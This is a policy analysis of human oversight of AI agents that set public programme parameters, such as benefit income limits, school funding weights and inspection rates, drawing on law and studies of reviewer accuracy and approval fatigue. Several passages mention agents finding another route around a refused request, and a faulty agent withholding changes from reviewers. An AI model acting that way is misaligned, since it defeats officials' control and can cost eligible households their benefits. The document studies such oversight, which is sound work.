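None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes benefits. A system already in use by then generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits agent put into use in November 2027 could run for more than two and a half years before it had to comply, provided its design didn't change significantly.

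### Automated decisions under data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects that is based solely on automated processing. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on explicit consent, or authorized by a law that includes suitable safeguards.

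In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended the GDPR's rule on automated decisions to some credit scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay their debts, and lenders decided whether to give them credit. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lenders drew strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that officials routinely follow.

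It doesn't extend easily to an income limit, which doesn't describe any particular person. A household that loses its benefit when the limit falls may be able to insist on a human reviewer, but the reviewer would normally only confirm that the household's income is above the new limit.

### Britain, Australia and Canada

Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 in February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Organisations may now automate significant decisions more widely if they tell people, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Social Security Act 1998 already allowed a computer to make benefit decisions in place of an official, but it doesn't give the computer a minister's power to make regulations. Under the Social Security Administration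 Act 1992, the minister reviews benefit rates each year and Parliament approves the order that raises them.

Australian social security law also allows computers to decide claims. From 10 December 2026, the amended Privacy Act requires many organisations, including federal agencies, to describe in their privacy policies how they use personal information in significant automated decisions. After Robodebt was exposed as illegal, the government promised a general legal framework for automated decisions, and it began consulting on one in late 2024. Separate rules govern changes to parameters. Legislated formulas raise pensions twice a year, and when a minister changes a number by legislative instrument, either house of Parliament can usually disallow the change.

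The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires Canada's federal departments to publish an impact assessment before using a system and to update it when the system's functions or scope change. The assessment assigns one of four impact levels, and at the upper two a person must make the final decision. Because the directive is about administrative decisions, it clearly covers software that helps decide someone's claim, but it may not cover an agent that only sets the threshold for all claims.

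### Approving future changes to medical software

American medical regulation provides the closest working model for approving a range of changes in advance. Normally, the manufacturer of an AI-enabled device needs a new Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, Congress has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device.

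Under the FDA's guidance, a manufacturer should provide three documents. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test each new version and deliver the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application, as long as each version passes the agreed tests. A change outside the plan may need a new review, and the manufacturer can't use the plan to give the device a new purpose.

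The table applies this model to three hypothetical plans, one for software that detects strokes on brain scans, one for Nevada's graduation score, and one for an income limit of 2,000 a month.

| | Stroke software | Graduation score | Income limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned change | Retraining on scans from more hospitals | Yearly retraining on new school records | Quarterly moves of up to 25, between 1,900 and 2,100 |
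| Test before the change | Finds at least as many strokes without more false alarms | Predicts graduation at least as well without large swings in schools' funding | Forecasts spending and the number of households that lose the benefit |
| Needs new approval | Detecting tumours | Removing race as an input, or moving the cutoff | Leaving the range, or choosing a new target |

The model can be applied fairly well to the graduation score. Analysts eventually learn which pupils graduated, so they can test a new version on past records before it affects any funding. In Nevada, such a plan would have made the yearly retraining visible to legislators, who could have limited how much of a district's money each retraining might shift.

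It fits the income limit less well, because there is no set of correct answers on which to test a limit. A more accurate stroke detector is better for nearly every patient, but a lower limit saves money by taking it from particular households. People also change their behavior in response to a limit, while brain scans don't change in response to the detector. The tests can confirm that the agent followed its plan, but not that 1,925 is a better limit than 1,975.

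Four steps of 25 would lower the limit from 2,000 to 1,900 within a year, so whoever approves the range accepts that every household with an income between those figures may lose the benefit. Similarly, an agent allowed to move Nevada's at-risk weight between 0.30 and 0.40 could lower it from 0.35 to 0.30. With about 63,000 eligible pupils, that would cut school funding by roughly 30 million dollars a year, and legislators should see that figure before they vote on the range.

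Under American law, when a manufacturer seeks clearance by comparing a new device with an older one that has a plan for later changes, it must use the older device as it was before any of those changes. This rule is worth copying. A benefits authority could compare each new limit with the one legislators first approved instead of last quarter's, so that a series of small steps doesn't pass unnoticed. The FDA is also independent of the companies that file the plans, a check that would be missing if a ministry approved its own agent's range.

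### Who may choose the number?

Coglianese and Lehr, two American scholars of administrative law, argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that agencies can lawfully rely on machine learning, even for making some rules. The US Constitution lets Congress delegate decisions if it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide them. A learning algorithm needs a precise objective, so in their view officials who set a lawful one keep control of the policy. An algorithm also has no business interests, which removes one of the usual objections to delegating public power to a private party.

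A recent Supreme Court ruling gives this view some support. American telephone companies pay a percentage of certain revenues into a fund for services in rural and poor areas. The percentage changes every quarter, based on forecasts from a private company. If the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) does nothing within 14 days, the new figure takes effect. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the court upheld the scheme six to three. The majority held that the statute gave the FCC sufficient guidance and that the private company only advised the agency. The dissenters objected that Congress had set no limit on the amount raised.

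So Congress can allow a number to change frequently without voting on each change. The ruling is weaker support for letting an agent set values that no official could reject, because the FCC kept the legal power to reject every figure.

Other scholars doubt that setting the goal is enough to settle the policy. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) described how programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefit system, changing policy without any public procedure. Mulligan and Bamberger argued in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that agencies often adopt policy choices built into the software they buy. They want officials to identify those choices, deliberate on them with experts and the public, and keep them open to challenge.

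Suppose an agent told to minimise mistakes can choose between two ways of verifying income. The strict method causes 1,000 wrong payments and 4,000 wrong refusals, while the lenient one causes 5,000 wrong payments and 1,000 wrong refusals. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the agent will choose the strict method, which scores 5,000 against 6,000. If a wrong refusal counts double, it will choose the lenient one, which scores 7,000 against 9,000. Whether 3,000 eligible households go without help therefore depends on the weight, which a programmer may simply have left at one. The simulated pandemic agent's reward contained a similar choice of weights.

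Coglianese and Lehr's argument holds where a legislature has fixed a measurable target and the main trade-offs. It is weaker where a law asks for "adequate support", because somebody has to turn that phrase into numbers. But if the critics' remedy meant a vote on every weight in a model, legislators would face thousands of figures whose effects they couldn't judge. Public approval matters most for the target, the relative importance of different errors, and the limits on how much people can gain or lose.

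Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied this principle strictly to benefit amounts in February 2010. Parliament had set the basic allowance for younger children at 60 per cent of a single adult's, without investigating what children need. The court held that the legislature must itself set the amounts needed for a decent minimum standard of living, using a transparent method and reliable figures, and must keep them under review. It ordered new calculations by the end of that year. Under that ruling, an agent could calculate how prices have changed, but the government couldn't justify a child's allowance with the output of a model that nobody can explain.

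## Where must people decide, and can they do it well?

Germany's constitutional court created a human checkpoint when it told parliament to set benefit amounts itself. At a human checkpoint, a named person or body must decide before the process continues. An authority that runs an agent can place checkpoints at seven points. Software can prepare each decision with forecasts and comparisons, but it has no authority to make a public choice, and its data are often incomplete.

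| Checkpoint | What people supply | What it costs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A choice between competing interests, such as lower spending and fewer wrong refusals | Months of political argument | A programmer's default settles the question |
| Metric | Knowledge of what the number leaves out | Audits and surveys | A state improves its error rate by dropping eligible families |
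| Approved range | Consent to the worst result inside the range | Forecasts for both ends of the range | Small steps add up to a cut that nobody approved |
| Update method | A judgement on who may gain or lose from a new formula or model | Technical staff and tests on past data | Retraining moves money between schools without a vote |
| Each parameter change | News from outside the data, such as a strike or a broken data feed | Delay and staff time | The agent corrects an error that doesn't exist |
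| Each affected case | Facts about one household | A caseworker's time for every case | The rule hits people it was never meant for |
| Decision to stop | Willingness to answer for the harm that stopping causes | Staff on call and a safe setting to return to | A faulty rule runs for years |

Human review at one point can't replace review at another. For example, an official who approves every change to a state's verification rules may find each one reasonable and never notice that the error rate is falling because families with irregular earnings have left the programme. Only a review of the metric would reveal this.

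Deciding who can stop the agent needs particular care. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of software that assesses applicants. Staff who deal with an applicant may ignore the software and make their own assessment, while people who watch the whole system may switch it off. But a benefits caseworker can't set aside an income limit, even when the result looks absurd, so they need a quick way to reach someone who can halt the agent's changes.

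### What approval does to stability

Waiting for approval adds to the delay in the loop. If the labour inspectorate's data arrive two quarters late, its correction strength must stay below 0.618 for the loop to be stable. If a committee then takes two more quarters to approve each change, the inspectorate acts on year-old figures and the limit falls to 0.347. Adding the committee would therefore destabilise an inspectorate that corrects half of the error each quarter, even if the committee approved every proposal unchanged.

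The inspectorate can restore stability by taking smaller steps or adjusting less often. To see the effect of each change before making the next, it would have to adjust every fifth quarter instead of every third.

How much approval reduces stability depends on how long it takes compared with the loop's existing delay. When adjustments are continuous, the stability limit is inversely proportional to the total delay. Adding two weeks for approval lowers the limit by about 6 per cent if the existing delay is 32 weeks, but halves it if the existing delay is two weeks. If a motorway toll changes every three minutes, people cannot approve each change in advance.

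The committee could avoid part of the extra delay by approving a formula and a maximum, such as "up to two points", and letting the agent calculate the number from the newest data on the day of the change. This already gives the agent a small approved range. If a change is easy to reverse, an official can also review it after it takes effect, which adds no delay.

People set the agent's goals, metrics and permitted ranges, and they can do this more slowly than the agent adjusts parameters. A legislature can debate a new target for six months while the agent keeps adjusting towards the old one. But if officials change the range whenever results disappoint them, they become a second controller with a long delay and can cause oscillation.

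### Fifty changes a week

Suppose an agent proposes 50 changes a week across an agency's programmes, and an official spends 30 minutes reviewing each. That takes 1,300 hours a year, or about three quarters of a full-time post. An official can read a forecast in half an hour but would hardly have time to discover that the data behind it are wrong. If two officials each spent four hours on every proposal, the agency would need about 12 full-time staff. If one official spent three minutes on each, the reviews would take 130 hours a year, and an agency short of money will be tempted to choose this option.

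In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners who supervise AI agents described giving up on reviewing the agents' requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the written policy allows.

### Do reviewers catch errors?

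Many governments assume that people can oversee algorithms well. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human input, though none of the seven defines it. Green found that most research contradicts the assumption behind all three approaches. People follow wrong advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the result worse. Police in London, for example, judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were.

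Green's criticism concerns people who judge one output at a time, so it applies to approving individual cases and, by extension, parameter changes. Green wants more human control over the larger choices. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it.

Newer experiments support much of this. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 hard multiple-choice questions about food assistance rules. Some caseworkers saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers set in advance how often these suggestions were right. Caseworkers without suggestions got 49 per cent right, and suggestions from the most accurate chatbots raised this by 27 percentage points.

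Wrong suggestions did a lot of harm, though. On the 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion, accuracy was 38 per cent without a chatbot and 18.5 per cent with the wrong suggestion. On the four easiest of these questions, it fell from 75 to 30 per cent. So an adviser that is usually right can improve the average answer while the people meant to catch its mistakes still miss them. The reviewer of a parameter change is there mainly to catch the rare bad proposal, so the harm from wrong suggestions is more relevant here than the average improvement.

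Medical experts resisted wrong AI advice better in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent, they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice, and in 29 they corrected a wrong judgement after correct advice. The 560 include assessments with correct advice, so the rate for wrong advice alone must be higher. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

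Expertise may explain some of the difference between studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the tendency to trust automated advice too much was weak or absent when experts did a task from their own work. Several studies that found a strong tendency used paid online participants with no stake in the result. The Los Angeles caseworkers were experienced, but many of the questions fell outside their daily work. Similarly, few officials judge an agent's proposed income limits in their daily work.

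### The errors that matter most are the hardest to see

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The workers caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits, but 31 per cent of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission.

An official would probably notice an income limit of 20,000 that should be 2,000, but could easily miss that the agent had mistaken a fall in applications for a fall in need, because every number in the proposal would be correct.

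Half of the workers in the experiment had to enter the right value whenever they called a figure wrong, and they flagged fewer figures than the others. They were no less accurate overall, because they also raised fewer false alarms. But if a reviewer's job is to catch rare serious errors, the approval form should let them reject a proposal without first working out a better one. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no consistent difference.

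Bias is another error that people seldom notice from a single proposal, because it may appear only as a pattern across hundreds of cases. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The 1,411 participants, by the European Commission's count, were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one programmed to be fair.

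### What happens after fifty prompts

The clearest figures on repeated decisions come from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, which used to ask users for permission before most actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of how well they review, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent if that share of requests were safe.

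A test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to the developer site Hyrax, people stopped 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while an automated classifier stopped 937 (89 per cent). The share that people stopped fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it released the data to explain why it was replacing manual approval with automated review in its own product. Still, the decline within a session fits what the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said about fatigue.

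Users also rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans but only 3 per cent of its individual actions. They may have read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with. Either way, the difference is a reason for officials to review the range and the update method before they review individual changes.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people are better protected when they set rules for an agent in advance. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second relied on automated review, and a third set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The standing rules blocked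 20 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action.

The rules failed mostly because people rarely used them to decide in advance. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The average number of requests fell from 18 to about 11, but people approved most of the overreaching actions the agent asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under these rules, a person had approved 133.

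The two sets of results are compatible. Yan's participants saw at most 18 requests, and Anthropic's testers did worst after 50, so approving every step may work for a short list but not a long one. For policy parameters, Yan's study suggests that approving a range should remove the need to confirm at least some changes within it. If a legislature lets an agent move an income limit between 1,900 and 2,100 but still requires an official to confirm every move, the range saves no approvals and may make the official less careful.

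### When people improved the decision

In child protection, people working with an algorithm have done well. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in an American child protection agency. Teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For randomly selected families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely a child was to be removed to foster care. Children in that group had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same.

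The teams used their own judgement as well as the score. They knew what the caller had alleged, and notes from their discussions suggest that the score drew their attention to changes in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This estimate is less certain than the fall in injuries, because the algorithm did not decide alone for any group of families. The trial shows what a score added to human judgement, but not whether a reviewer can catch an agent's bad proposal.

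Unlike the clicking programmer, these workers had information the algorithm didn't use, full authority to disagree with it, and colleagues to argue with. Every team had all three, so the trial can't show how much each one helped.

Evidence is mixed on whether more time helps people catch errors. In the emissions experiment, people who spent longer missed fewer errors after adjustment for other factors, but they also flagged more correct figures as wrong. The extra time may not be why they missed fewer errors, since careful people may take longer anyway. Officials with formal authority to refuse a proposal may still not use it if refusing makes them miss a target for cases processed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends that overriding the system not harm an official's career, and that training include cases in which the system is known to be wrong.

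Feedback on past decisions has the least direct evidence, but the case for it is strong. In the Los Angeles experiment, there was almost no correlation (0.04) between caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy and its actual accuracy. The EU Policy Lab recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance, though its experiment didn't test whether that works.

### Outcome data and a name

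Reviewers' impressions of a tool are not a reliable measure of whether it improves their work. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, built a tool that drafts follow-up questions for staff who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. Staff rated it highly, and its questions were much better than those in old case files. But in a randomised trial, staff who used the tool worked no better or faster than staff without it. An agency that had relied on staff ratings or on a comparison with past files would have concluded that the tool helped.

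An official who approves parameter changes should therefore see what happened after earlier approvals. Suppose the agent forecast that cutting an income limit from 2,000 to 1,975 would make 3,000 households lose the benefit, the official approved the cut on that basis, and 5,000 households lost it. That record is a better reason to doubt the next forecast than anything in the agent's explanation. Such records also matter more as AI improves. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, which makes visible reasoning a weaker basis for oversight.

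The agency can also test its reviewers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends measuring how long they take and how often they refuse, and planting wrong proposals that the system blocks before they take effect. A reviewer who catches five of 20 planted errors in a year has an estimated detection rate of 25 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 9 to 49 per cent. That interval is wide, but it is enough to show that the agency shouldn't count on this checkpoint.

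Someone also has to be responsible for the decision. Srinivasan and Matthews (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that diffusion of responsibility accounts for much of the gap in safety between teams of AI agents and single agents, and that a designated safety lead helped to close it. Although they studied AI agents rather than people, government faces a similar risk. A proposal can pass through a data team, a policy team and a committee, each of which assumes that another has checked it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the tendency to trust automated output too much seems to vary with accountability.

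Green warns that oversight rules can shift the blame for a bad algorithm onto junior staff who had no real power over it. The person named as responsible should therefore be senior enough to refuse a change, stop the agent and ask for an audit, and should have the outcome data when deciding.

### Three positions on oversight

Some people want a person to approve every change. The strongest reason is democratic, because a household that loses its benefit can find out who decided and, at least indirectly, vote that person out. Officials may also know something the agent doesn't, such as that a sudden fall in applications came from a website failure. Requiring approval takes little time and does little harm to stability when a number changes once a year, but if it changes every week, the evidence on repeated prompts suggests that people would soon approve changes without properly checking them.

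A second group would have people set the range for the agent's adjustments and handle exceptions, much as the OECD working group describes agentic AI. This lets people focus on the decisions with the largest consequences while the agent acts on fresh data.

Its weak point is the definition of an exception. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. If the agent chooses which changes to refer, a faulty agent may refer none. A separate program should apply fixed thresholds, and officials should look at a random sample of routine changes. The range has to cover related parameters too, because agents tend to look for another route when someone refuses a request. An agent that can't lower the income limit might save the same money by demanding more documents.

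Others would rule out automatic changes wherever livelihoods are at stake, because restoring a benefit doesn't undo an eviction and claimants can't go elsewhere. Green also argues that governments should not use some algorithms, such as those that violate fundamental rights or are untrustworthy, even with human oversight.

Taken literally, this position would forbid raising pensions each year in line with prices, which protects livelihoods because it is automatic. The position is more convincing if it bans only changes that depend on an agent's judgement and allows published formulas that anyone can calculate.

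Much of the disagreement comes from having different parameters in mind. Someone thinking of parking prices pictures mistakes that are easy to undo, fast data and a simple count of parked cars, while someone thinking of disability benefits pictures irreversible harm, slow data and a spending figure that is a poor measure of need. Review capacity also matters, since a ministry with two analysts can't honestly promise to examine 2,600 changes a year. People who agreed on reversibility, data delays, trust in the metric and review capacity would probably agree on most practical cases, though they could still differ about whether a machine should ever be allowed to choose a number that governs someone's income.

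### Three designs

The designs below apply this reasoning to the benefit limit, the pupil weight and the inspection rate. They are inferences from the evidence, and no government has tested them in this form.

| | Benefit income limit | Pupil weight | Inspection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the authority undo a mistake? | Only partly | Hardly at all during a school year | Mostly, with the next round of visits |
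| Delay | Two quarters | About four years | Two quarters |
| Trust in the metric | Low, because spending doesn't measure need | Low, because few outcomes are known in time | High, if a random sample continues |
| Automatic changes | Price increases by a published formula | None | Within 10 to 16 per cent |
| Who decides the rest | The minister, subject to parliament | The legislature | The chief inspector |

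For the benefit limit, the agent forecasts and recommends, and the minister decides once a year. If the data are two quarters late and approval takes one more, the effect of each decision still appears before the next one, so human approval does not reduce stability. A proposal to lower the limit from 2,000 to 1,975 should include the number of households that would lose the benefit, which is about 3,000 if the 12,000 households between 1,900 and 2,000 are evenly spread.

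Parliament could also approve in advance a temporary increase that starts when unemployment passes a set level. Ending the increase would be a cut for households that had come to rely on it, so the end date or the condition for ending it should be public from the start. The minister should suspend further reductions if successful appeals cast doubt on the rule itself.

An agent should not adjust the pupil weight based on graduation rates. A pupil who brings a school extra money at 14 graduates at about 18, so a controller that adjusted the weight every year would get data on the effects of each change four years late. Its correction strength would have to stay below 0.347 for the system to remain stable, and at that limit a full oscillation would take 18 years, longer than a child spends at school.

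Setting the weight is also a budget decision, since each hundredth of a point moves about $6 million a year in Nevada. Legislators should set it before districts write their budgets in spring, using the agent's forecasts for each district. The state superintendent should compare the old and new versions of the model that identifies at-risk pupils before approving each retraining. If a district would lose a third of its money under the new version, the superintendent could phase in the loss or reject that version.

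**The inspection rate** is the best candidate for automatic adjustment, provided that the inspectorate keeps its random sample. The agent could move the rate between 10 and 16 per cent, by at most two percentage points once every three quarters. With 20,000 sites, that means 2,000 to 3,200 visits a year, so whoever approves the range has to pay for enough inspectors for 3,200. The lower bound protects building workers if a run of lucky samples makes sites look safer than they are.

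Even here, people could review every change. If the agent adjusted a separate rate for each of 40 districts every third quarter, it would make about 53 changes a year, and spending half an hour on each would take 27 hours. The chief inspector can review the changes after they take effect, alongside the results of earlier ones, and reverse any that look wrong. The agent would need advance approval only for changes outside the range, or when hospital records show more injuries while the breach rate is falling.
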